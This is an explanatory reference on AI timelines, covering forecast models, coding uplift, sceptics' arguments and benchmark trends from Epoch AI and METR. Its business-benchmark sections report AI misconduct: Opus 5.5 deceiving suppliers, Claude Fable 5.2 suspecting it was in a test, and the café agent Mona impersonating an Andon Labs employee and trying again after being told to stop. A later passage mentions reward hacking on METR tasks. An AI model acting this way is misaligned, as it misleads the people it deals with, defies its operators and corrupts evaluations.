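With Lifland's median inputs, the model behind *AI 2027* predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than Automated Coder, in January 2027. The first version of the new model, released in December 2025, predicted it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project divided the five years roughly as follows:

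| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Compute for experiments included as an input | 1 year |

The largest change corrected two mistakes in how the older model represented AI's effect on progress. One was that it left out diminishing returns, so if AI permanently doubled the pace of software research, algorithmic efficiency grew twice as fast forever.

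The other was that the older model overestimated how much partly capable AI would speed up research. It assumed that AI halfway to the milestone would provide half the final speedup on a logarithmic scale. For example, if a superhuman coder made research 16 times faster, AI at the halfway point would make it 4 times faster. The new model gives a much smaller speedup at that stage. About half of this difference came from a bug in the old code.

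These corrections weaken the claim that AI-written code was already shortening timelines in 2025, because the group had concluded that early automation would speed up research much less than it first thought.

### Three ways of dating Automated Coder

To get a date from the model, the forecasters need to know how capable AI must be to count as an Automated Coder. In December 2025 they relied on time horizons alone. The August 2026 version has three methods, and each forecaster chooses how to weight them.

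The time-horizon method extends METR's trend until it reaches the horizon the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder would need. METR's data make this the easiest trend to measure, but nobody knows what horizon is required. The AI Futures Project is not sure that any finite horizon would be enough.

The revenue method projects the leading AI developer's annualised revenue forward until it reaches the level the forecasters would expect of a company that had just automated its coding. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is about a year's progress. The forecasters expect this to slow and use a current growth rate of five- to sevenfold a year. But revenue is an indirect measure of coding ability, because it also depends on profit margins and on how much of its compute a company uses to serve customers.

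The forecasters give the most weight to the third method, coding uplift. They choose values for today's uplift and how fast it is growing, adjust the model to match, and use it to predict the date of Automated Coder. They consider the required uplift much less uncertain than the required time horizon, but uplift is hard to measure.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident in them. He had guessed the inputs before calculating the results. However, the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs and all three methods use the same projection of effective compute. The group acknowledges that it might have unconsciously favoured inputs that supported its members' existing views. Lifland had also seen the results of a simplified version of the uplift method before he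 set his own uplift inputs.

### The uplift forecast, step by step

The simplified version needs only three numbers: today's uplift *U*, the uplift *R* that an Automated Coder would provide, and the time *d* in which uplift minus one doubles. The wait is

*d* × log₂((*R* − 1) ÷ (*U* − 1))

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2x, a required uplift of 20x and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028. The table shows how the date changes with other inputs.

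| Uplift today | Required uplift | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 20x | 5 months | 4.25 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2x | 20x | 5 months | 6.6 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 4x | 20x | 5 months | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2x | 32x | 5 months | 5.0 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 2x | 20x | 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 months | November 2027 |
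| 2x | 20x | 10 months | 4.25 | 42 months | February 2030 |

People who disagree widely about today's uplift can still get fairly similar dates. An uplift of 4x means fifteen times as much extra output as an uplift of 1.2x, but the dates are only 20 months apart, because each halving of the extra output adds one doubling time to the wait. An error in the doubling time matters more because it affects every remaining doubling.

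Kokotajlo's 2x is a compromise between conflicting estimates. The highest is 4x, the average in an Anthropic survey. Greenblatt evidently doubts that figure, since he promises in the title of one of his posts, which Wiblin lists, to shorten his timelines radically if it were true. He privately estimated 1.7x for all AI research labour, and the figure for coding alone is presumably higher. The lowest estimate is 1.04x, the bottom of the range in a METR study. That figure would put Automated Coder in about April 2030. METR thought its result was probably too low because developers who found AI useful were less willing to take part.

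The evidence for the five-month doubling time is weaker. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's surveys of its staff gave an uplift of 1.25x for a model released in September 2025 and 4x for Mythos Preview seven months later. Taken literally, these figures mean that uplift minus one grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The group lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then lengthened it to five months because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower.

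If staff overstate the extra output by the same proportion each time, the error affects the estimate of today's uplift but not the doubling time. But some of the apparent growth could come from differences between the two surveys. The earlier figure was the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, while the later one was a geometric mean.

The simplified forecast does not assume that AI-written code makes AI improve faster. If larger training runs alone kept uplift doubling every five months, the forecast date would be the same. Coding is used here only as evidence that the milestone is near. The full model adds the feedback loop, along with limits on the growth of compute and staff, and its results are similar. That could mean the loop has little effect before Automated Coder arrives, or that the limits roughly offset it.

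The forecasters apply their own judgement to the full model's results. With Halstead's inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the chances to 60% and 80%. One of his concerns was that AI's technical skill might improve faster than its judgement and its reliability in doing what people want. Engineers would then have to keep supervising it closely, and uplift would grow more slowly than the trend implies.

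## The case that general AI is still far off

Sceptics can accept nearly all the evidence that AI has become good at programming and still expect general AI to take decades. They argue that current training methods improve AI mostly on work a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, and that success there is weak evidence of how well AI will do the rest of what people do. Wiblin considers this the strongest case for longer timelines, although he expects general AI fairly soon.

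### What sceptics think is missing

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, argues that neural networks do well on problems that resemble their training data and fail unpredictably on others. In his view, more data and compute widen the range of familiar problems but do not produce a system that reasons reliably outside that range. LeCun reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that current models lack physical understanding.

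Another version of the argument was popular inside the AI industry in late 2025. Wiblin traces it to interviews by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in which guests argued that AI could not do significant jobs until it became about 100 times more reliable, gained "continual learning" or changed in some other major way. Continual learning means building up skills from experience. 80,000 Hours explains that a new employee usually becomes much more capable over the first few months, while a model soon stops improving. Patel thought models were becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted.

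Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and said it would take a decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer and compared their arrival to a magnitude-9 earthquake. The second statement was about programming, so it does not show that he also changed his mind about general AI, though Wiblin describes the shift as a complete reversal.

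### Why checkable work improves fastest

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model towards the attempts that score well, so it needs a score that takes little time and few resources to produce and is hard to raise without doing the task well. A program can score code by running tests, and mathematics by comparing the answer with a known solution or checking a proof.

Running a business provides no such score. A manager's decision may take months to affect profits, and by then the weather, competitors and other decisions have affected them too. Nobody can rerun the year with a different decision to see what would have happened. Even a developer willing to wait a year for each result would get far too few results to train on.

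AI's lead in coding over other work also comes partly from companies' priorities. According to Wiblin, they have worked harder on coding than on any other skill because training works well for it, programmers are expensive, and better coding could help automate AI research. Some of the gap might therefore close if companies put the same effort into other skills.

Greenblatt points out in his Redwood Research post that easy checking helps twice. It provides a training score, and it also lets a finished model write tests, run them and keep fixing its work until they pass. A bad decision then rarely ruins the project. He distinguishes three kinds of task:

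- tasks the AI can easily check for itself as it works;
- tasks a developer can score during training, but the AI cannot easily check;
- tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

AI seems to do much better on the first kind than on the second, and the drop from the second to the third is smaller. If he is right, AI's most striking software results come more from checking its work along the way than from better training scores. It would lose that advantage in a job without clear tests, however good its training.

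### How much training carries over

Spillover is the improvement in a model's hard-to-check work that comes from training it on work that can be checked. If spillover is strong, companies might be able to build models with human-level management or research judgement by continuing to train them on code and mathematics. If it is weak, they could build superhuman programmers that are still mediocre at running a small business.

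Training models to reason has improved their other abilities much less than training them to follow instructions did. Instruction training improved models across almost everything users asked for, including requests unlike the training examples, which gave researchers some reason to expect that reasoning training would carry over strongly too. A senior employee at one AI company told Wiblin that the weaker carryover had lengthened his timelines, because it ruled out one path to unexpectedly rapid progress. The agents that impressed programmers at the end of 2025 do not prove that reasoning training carries over strongly, since 80,000 Hours attributes their abilities to direct training on agent tasks.

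In July 2026 Wiblin knew of no published estimate of how much reinforcement learning on code and mathematics improves a model's performance on unrelated work, though he thought AI companies might have measured it internally. One could test this cleanly by giving extra training of this kind to one of two identical copies of a model, then comparing both on unrelated work. Comparing successive commercial models cannot isolate the effect, because companies also change model size and other training.

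Greenblatt's experience suggests that taste and judgement do not currently carry over well from one field to another. He thinks they improve mainly through pretraining or through reinforcement learning in the same field. He estimates that pretraining advances at perhaps a half to a third of the pace of AI overall, so work that depended on pretraining alone would need six to nine years to improve as much as AI overall improves in three. That would delay progress in such work without blocking it permanently, and he expected pretraining to advance unusually quickly in 2026.

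### Tests of messy work

Wiblin calls work "messy" when it has unclear goals, scattered information and delayed results. AI now does very well on professional tasks that lack those features. *GDPval*, an OpenAI test by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, uses tasks based on the work of professionals in 44 occupations. Wiblin reports that when OpenAI released the test in September 2025, the best models beat the professionals about 40% of the time. By July 2026, graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time.

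The later graders were AI models and may have favoured AI work, but less than a year earlier AI graders had preferred the human work, so the gains were probably real, even if 5% is too low. The gains also count against the strictest version of the sceptics' argument, because many professional documents have no single correct answer that a program could check. But the tasks are well defined and separate, so they leave out much of what makes a whole job difficult.

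Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) introduced a test with much messier material. It has 91 tasks in four simulated projects, each lasting several weeks, in fields such as data science and corporate strategy. To produce a financial model or a board presentation, an AI has to work with hundreds of files, some of which contradict each other. The four projects together contain nearly 2,000 files, with more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages.

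Claude Fable 5, the best-performing model in June 2026, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. No model scored above 50% on 31 of the tasks. The stronger models passed about 55% of the checks that required only the instructions, but around 40% of those that required five or more files. Weaker models often submitted unusable work or nothing at all, while stronger ones more often failed by missing a requirement, sometimes one hidden in the files.

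The 3% figure is strict because one missed requirement counts as failure, and the launch results include no human score for comparison. The test also leaves out continual learning, since the AI starts each task without its own earlier work. Newer models have since outperformed Claude Opus 5, released in July, in the rankings of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led in early December with 1,811 points to Opus 5's 1,653, but these scores rank models against each other and do not measure how many tasks the newer ones complete perfectly.

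### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI by having it run businesses, designed Vending-Bench 2. A model gets $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and deal with dishonest sellers, late deliveries and refund requests. Its score is the money it has at the end.

According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000. The estimate is based on what a good strategy could earn each day, not on human runs of the simulation. Wiblin notes that the best approach is rather odd, since it involves bargaining suppliers' prices down to almost nothing and selling only high-margin products. Models do poorly partly because they rarely stop to work out how to maximise profit.

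The table combines results from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), as of September 2026.

| Model | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 17% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | 15% |
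| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |

Models were finishing with about $1,000 in mid-2025, so the best result grew roughly fifteenfold in a little over a year. Two more doublings would bring it to the human estimate. But the gains were uneven. OpenAI's models improved a good deal between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, while Anthropic's newest Opus model made less money than two older ones. Each average comes from only five or six runs, and the margin of error for Opus 5 is about $2,100.

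A low score does not always mean a lack of business ability. Wiblin notes that some models made less money because their developers had trained them to avoid ruthless tactics, although Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 still deceived suppliers. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the model suspected it was in a test and recalled details from the paper describing the test. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trick and placed only small orders, so it paid more than the wholesale price.

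### A real shop and a real café

Andon Labs also put AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) says the company gave Luna, an agent using Anthropic's Claude, $100,000, a credit card and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Luna manages two human employees. The founders say they want to find out what AI can and cannot do, not to build a profitable chain of shops.

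Luna, an AI store manager, handled daily operations fairly well but gave almost no thought to long-term strategy. The shop's bank balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, though rent would account for $22,500 of that, and a human manager with the same lease might have lost money too. Luna's memory was a clearer weakness. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it had forgotten the attendance policy it had written.

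Mona, the agent running the café, hired two baristas and arranged electricity and broadband. It also ordered 120 eggs, although the café could not cook them, invented a floor plan for an outdoor seating application, and impersonated an Andon Labs employee while trying to get an alcohol licence. After the company told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name.

A Stockholm café run by an AI called Mona sold $10,378 of food and drink in two months while its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000, so it spent about $2.50 for every dollar of sales. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that by November the café made fewer than 10 sales on most days. On many days, Mona cost at least as much to run as the café took in. Early sales averaged about $170 a day, and fewer than 10 purchases would have to average more than $17 each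 to match that, so business had probably declined.

These are only two businesses, and neither has a human-run equivalent for comparison. Many cafés run by people also fail. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* covers more cases by having models invent and run real businesses. In early December, its 15 listed ventures had made 12 sales in total, and each was losing money, with losses ranging from $18 to $503. Small early losses are normal for a new business, so the lack of customers is more worrying than the lack of profit.

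Even so, AI has become better at messy work. Wiblin says it still fails, but no longer catastrophically. In AI Village, a project that gives groups of models real-world goals, earlier models often forgot what they were doing and needed people to step in. More recent ones stay on track better but spend too long planning. Their successes include raising $2,000 for charity and attracting 23 people to an event in a park.

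### The reliability objection

A company cannot replace its staff with AI that fails half the time, so a 50% time horizon makes AI look closer to doing whole jobs than it is. METR uses 50% because its measurements are most precise there. In its early results, the 80% horizon was roughly a fifth to a quarter of the 50% horizon.

The table gives a sense of how much reliability matters. It uses a simple curve in which the odds of success equal the 50% horizon divided by the length of the task, which makes the 50% horizon four times as long as the 80% horizon. It starts with a model whose 50% horizon is 12 hours and assumes that horizons double every four months.

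| Success rate | Longest task at that rate | Wait until it reaches 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | None |
| 80% | 3 hours | 8 months |
| 90% | 1 hour 20 minutes | 13 months |
| 99% | 7 minutes | 27 months |

The gap could be much wider in practice. Greenblatt predicted that by the end of 2026, for large software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, the 50% horizon would be years to decades but the 90% horizon only hours or days. The difference is at least a hundredfold, compared with ninefold in the table.

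METR's human comparison may also overstate AI's abilities, because the people METR timed were new to the software they worked on. Wiblin thinks an experienced employee might finish some tasks in a tenth of the time. If that applied to every task, horizons would be ten times shorter, and AI would need another 13 months to make up the difference.

Both adjustments delay a forecast by only a year or two as long as the trend continues. Tasks that AI never completes are a harder problem. By METR's rule of thumb, as Wiblin reports it, a model with a 50% success rate on a set of tasks completes about a third of them every time, a third some of the time and a third never. Greenblatt likewise attributes most failures to differences between tasks rather than chance.

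Repeated attempts therefore help less than the 50% figure suggests. If a model always succeeds at a third of tasks, always fails at another third and succeeds half the time at the rest, five attempts at each task raise its overall success rate from 50% to 66%, and further attempts can't raise it above 67%. If it instead had a 50% chance on every attempt at every task, it would succeed within five attempts 97% of the time. Someone also has to recognise which attempt worked, which is easy for code with good tests but hard for a business plan.

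Sceptics worry that some of the tasks current models never complete require an ability that more training of the current kind will not provide. Newer models have completed tasks that earlier ones never did, and future models could gradually complete the rest. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model assumes that the automated share of coding eventually reaches 100%. If it levelled off below that, engineers would still have to do the remaining work, however long the average time horizon became.

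### What recent progress answers

The strongest reply to the sceptics is that useful coding agents arrived without the breakthroughs many had called necessary. Wiblin saw no progress on continual learning or world models before Claude Opus 4.5 impressed programmers in late 2025. He thinks further scaling made errors at each step rare enough for agents to finish long projects. An agent with a 1% chance of a fatal error at each step completes a 100-step project 37% of the time. Cutting the chance to 0.1% raises that to 90%, so steady improvement can make agents suddenly seem useful.

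Scores also rose quickly on benchmarks that had seemed well out of reach, including ARC-AGI-3 and Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest of Epoch AI's mathematics problems. The Forecasting Research Institute found that its experts were underestimating benchmark progress. This is a reason to give less weight to their doubts about how fast AI will improve on similar tests, but it is weaker evidence against their long median dates, because those are for AI that can do most professional jobs.

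The sceptics' explanation predicts rapid progress in mathematics, where answers are easy to check. ARC-AGI-3 is more of a problem for Marcus's argument, because players have to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. But unlike a café, the games still have clear goals and give quick feedback.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. According to Wiblin, the model listed possible ways to disprove it and worked through them until one succeeded. Everything the disproof needed was already in the mathematical literature, and a human mathematician had started on the same approach but given up because it was so laborious. The result shows that AI can make discoveries by combining wide knowledge with a long search, but it is less clear evidence of the sudden insight that some sceptics think AI lacks.

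These replies greatly weaken the claim that AI needs a new design before it can do long, valuable work, but they do not establish that spillover is strong. Existing tests also cannot show whether AI is improving faster at messy work or at tidy work, because a vending machine's profit and a coding time horizon have no common scale.

How much this matters depends on the milestone. AI could become an Automated Coder without being able to run a shop, though engineers still need judgement when a specification is vague. The sceptics' argument applies more strongly to full automation of AI research, because Greenblatt thinks that most of that research needs either expensive experiments or good taste. Weak spillover could delay AI that can do almost any job by many years. Wiblin says that if the Andon Labs shops began to make a profit and compete successfully with human managers, he would take it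 as strong evidence that AI was close to doing entire jobs.

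## Whether AI progress has sped up, and what the timing says about the cause

AI progress very probably sped up in 2024. The two main series, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon, both steepened around the time companies released the first reasoning models. AI coding agents became useful too late to have caused that change. A further speed-up at Anthropic since October 2025 is less certain, but AI-assisted coding could have contributed to it, given the timing.

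### How the ECI combines benchmarks

A single benchmark can track progress for only a few years, because early models all fail it and later ones all score near 100%. The ECI covers a longer period by combining many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* put the number at nearly 40, and it has since passed 50. The formula resembles those that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers:

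expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If *a* were 0.2, a model ten points more capable should score 88%, and one twenty points more capable should score 98%.

Epoch AI finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best match all the known scores. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark. GPT-4 and GPT-5 can be placed on the same scale even if they share few benchmarks, as long as scores from other models link the benchmarks used for each.

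The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI also recalculates every score as it adds models and tests. GPT-4 scored about 126 in the data that Epoch AI used in September 2026, but 122 by November, according to Globaia, a site that charts the index. The measured gap between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore doubled from about four points to eight, although neither model had changed.

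The online essay *General capability* compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. The claim that the pace of progress has doubled assumes that an ECI point near 150 is worth as much as one near 120. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this assumption in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They note that the ECI has risen almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, so each point has corresponded to roughly the same percentage increase in compute.

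### The change of slope in 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looked for a change in pace among 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The researchers kept only the 17 scores that set a new record. For each of 5,000 possible dates, they fitted two straight lines that met on that date. The best fit placed the change on 8 April 2024, with the record rising by 8.3 points a year before then and 15.5 points a year afterwards.

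The exact figures are uncertain. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data, and 90% of the results put the speed-up between 1.3x and 3.1x and the bend between March 2023 and August 2024. Two lines fitted better than one in 80% to 90% of resamples, depending on how heavily the test penalised the extra complexity. The method also looks for a single sudden change, but the paper acknowledges that real accelerations might be more gradual.

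Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier models' results on four measures of progress, then checked how well each curve predicted later models' results. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best description across all three was one line for reasoning models and another for the rest, with the reasoning line starting higher and rising two to three times as fast. Several other curves did almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact pattern of growth.

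Epoch AI's updated trends from September 2026 show that reasoning models had gained 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models between March 2023 and February 2025.

The April and September dates for the change probably differ because the methods treat a jump differently. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, Epoch AI's reasoning line was already almost five points above its other line. The two lines would cross in about February 2024 if extended backwards. A method that requires its lines to meet cannot include a jump, so it has to start the steeper line earlier. The April date is therefore weak evidence that the change began before reasoning models appeared.

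### The flat year after GPT-4

How large the acceleration looks also depends on the starting date. The table divides Epoch AI's earlier dataset at two record-setting models.

| Period | Points gained | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 (GLaM) to March 2023 (GPT-4) | 16.8 | 13 |
| March 2023 to February 2024 (Claude 3 Opus) | 0.8 | 1 |
| February 2024 to November 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 27.4 | 16 |

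GPT-4 was far ahead of its competitors, and nearly a year passed before another company released a slightly better model. On these figures, progress was fast, stopped for a year, and then sped up again. The average of 8.3 points a year before April 2024 covers both the first fast period and the flat year.

The early scores are too imprecise to establish that reading. The score for Google's GLaM ranges from 89 to 116, enough to change the first rate completely. Epoch AI says that leaving out models from before 2023 makes little difference to its conclusions, but the remaining data would then begin with the flat year, so this does not resolve the concern about the starting date.

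### How METR fits a time horizon

METR's series is a useful check because its tasks have a length in hours. METR gives each model software tasks and records how often it succeeds. It then fits a curve on which success falls as tasks get longer for people:

odds of success = (*H* ÷ *t*)ᵇ

Here *t* is how long a person would need for the task, *H* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that METR reads the 80% horizon from the same curve, at the task length where the model is expected to succeed 80% of the time.

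The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. These figures imply a *b* of about 0.6 and a 90% horizon of about seven minutes. The model set a record at 50%, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models, so a forecaster watching only the 80% horizon would have seen no progress.

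To find the trend, METR fits a straight line through the logarithms of the record horizons against release date. The slope gives the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports these results for its old and new sets of tasks:

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth a year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6x |
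| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7x |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

METR did not retest models from before 2023, so the top row uses their old scores in both columns. The periods also overlap. The 196-day average since 2019 includes the recent fast years, so earlier progress was slower than that average suggests.

This series also has a flat stretch. On the new tasks, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and the November version had one of 3.6. Horizons doubled every 151 days on average between the March version and Claude Opus 4.5, or every 116 days if measured from the November version.

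But the flat stretch cannot explain all of the acceleration in METR's series. Using METR's original scores, horizons doubled about every 200 days from GPT-3 in 2020 to GPT-4 in March 2023. Since 2024 they have doubled more than twice as fast, so they did not simply return to their earlier pace. METR's series is therefore stronger evidence of a real acceleration than the ECI is.

### Weaknesses in the horizon data

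The new set has 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. If the estimates were twice the true times, the horizons of the latest models could be one doubling too high. Horizons doubled about 6.5 times between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, so removing one doubling would lengthen the average doubling time over that period from 116 days to about 137.

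In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling error, which lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. That is about a third of a doubling, and on its own it would lengthen the doubling time from 116 days to roughly 122. Neither problem is large enough to return the doubling time to the earlier trend's 196 days.

The choice of tasks matters more. Changing the set lowered the two GPT-4 scores by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, which it attributes to revisions like these, although it also retested only some of the earlier models. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. It considers the new set better but has no fixed rule for which tasks belong in it.

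Models can also exploit loopholes to pass a test without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR rewrote or removed tasks that made this easy. Any remaining loopholes would tend to exaggerate the acceleration if newer models are better at finding them.

The people METR timed were new to the code, so every horizon could be several times too long. Their inexperience would distort the doubling time only if familiarity with the code saved a larger or smaller share of the time on long tasks than on short ones.

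The tasks have also become too easy. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the new set as nearly saturated. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and by April 2026 the longest measured horizon was about 17 hours. Globaia gives a doubling time of 129 days for the period since 2023, almost the same as the January figure. The series shows no sign of a further acceleration by the spring, but it cannot be used to determine what happened later.

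### What the dates rule out

The order of events helps to separate the possible causes.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best estimate of the bend in the ECI, if there was no jump |
| September 2024 | OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models |
| October 2024 | Epoch AI's estimate of a bend in METR's time horizons |
| February 2025 | Anthropic released Claude Code |
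| Late 2025 | Programmers widely found coding agents useful |

AI-written code cannot have caused the change in 2024, because useful coding agents did not yet exist. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, argues that AI sped up researchers' work only 18 months or more after the change, once they had models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. He relies on anecdotes, but more formal evidence supports his view for early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues note that when Claude Code came out, estimates of AI's effect on engineering work were not conclusively above zero. In December 2025, Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* described coding agents as the area where the year's progress was most noticeable.

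The arrival of reasoning models fits the dates much better, and the pattern across tests supports that explanation. The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning. The fourth measure in Epoch AI's report, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, and recent reinforcement learning had not focused on those conditions. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

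The pattern also makes multimodal capability an unlikely cause, since mathematics and programming problems rarely depend on images or sound.

Timing cannot show which part of the new approach mattered, because within a few months companies increased reinforcement learning, let models use more compute to answer, and trained them to write out intermediate steps. Something else also seems to have contributed. The models that Epoch AI classes as non-reasoning gained only 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4, but 11 points in the year to February 2025. Reasoning models may therefore account for much of the acceleration, but not all of it.

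By September 2026, the ECI trend had not steepened again, as it should have if coding agents had greatly sped up the whole industry once they became useful. The highest score at the start of that month was 162.5, slightly below the trend of about 165. If the pace had doubled since December, it would have added roughly ten points by then, which would have been obvious. But a 20% increase would have added only about two points, well within the normal scatter. The public data are therefore evidence against a large industry-wide effect but not against a modest one.

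### A check against compute and algorithms

The growth of training compute and algorithmic efficiency provides another way to test the cause. The check below is this reference's own arithmetic, with inputs from Cunningham and colleagues. By their estimate, each unit of natural logarithm in effective compute adds about 6.5 ECI points, or 15 points for every tenfold increase. If compute grows 4.5x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x, the predicted gain is

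6.5 × (ln 4.5 + ln 3) = 6.5 × 2.60 ≈ 17 points a year

| Compute growth a year | Efficiency growth a year | Predicted ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3x | 16 |
| 4.5x | 3x | 17 |
| 5x | 3x | 18 |
| 4.5x | 10x | 25 |
| 2x | 3x | 12 |
| 4.5x | None | 10 |

The observed rate since 2024 is 14 to 16 points a year, close to the main prediction. Steady growth in compute and algorithms is therefore enough to explain the recent pace, but not why the pace changed. The same inputs predict 17 points a year for the period before April 2024, when the index was rising by about 8 points a year.

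The mismatch is awkward because the estimates of 4.5x and 3x date from 2024 and mostly describe the earlier period, so they should fit that period best. 2023 may have been an unusually slow year, with the index later returning to the rate its inputs would support. Alternatively, the estimate of 6.5 points may be too high for the earlier models, and reasoning methods may then have made effective compute grow faster than these figures assume. The arithmetic is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

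The estimate of 6.5 points is uncertain because it comes from comparing different models. Newer models usually have both more compute and better algorithms, so some of the gains attributed to compute may have come from algorithms. Adding algorithmic progress separately would then count those gains twice. If the 6.5 points already included all the gains from algorithms, the right prediction would be 10 points a year, which is closer to the old rate than the new one.

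There is also little reliable information about training compute since 2024. Some 2025 training runs were modest in size, so compute may have grown only twofold a year. Algorithmic efficiency would then have had to grow more than fourfold a year to produce 14 points. In that case, the close match with recent progress could be a coincidence, with faster growth in efficiency offsetting slower growth in compute.

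### Anthropic's progress since October 2025

METR's study of Anthropic, which prompted the November forecast revisions, took 11 weeks and came out on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Globaia, the pace rose from about 15 points a year to 29.

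The result includes models that Anthropic had not released, which helps explain why public data up to September did not show it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi argues that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. He thinks the internal models rule out that reading. The estimate was about 1.7x before METR added the newest models.

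METR also gets a smaller speed-up, 1.4x, when it adds other companies' models to the trend. That figure would be more accurate if Anthropic trailed its competitors in 2025 and some of its rapid progress was catching up. It would be too low if competitors had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the opposite possibility that Anthropic optimises for its own internal tests and so scores higher on its own index than on Epoch AI's.

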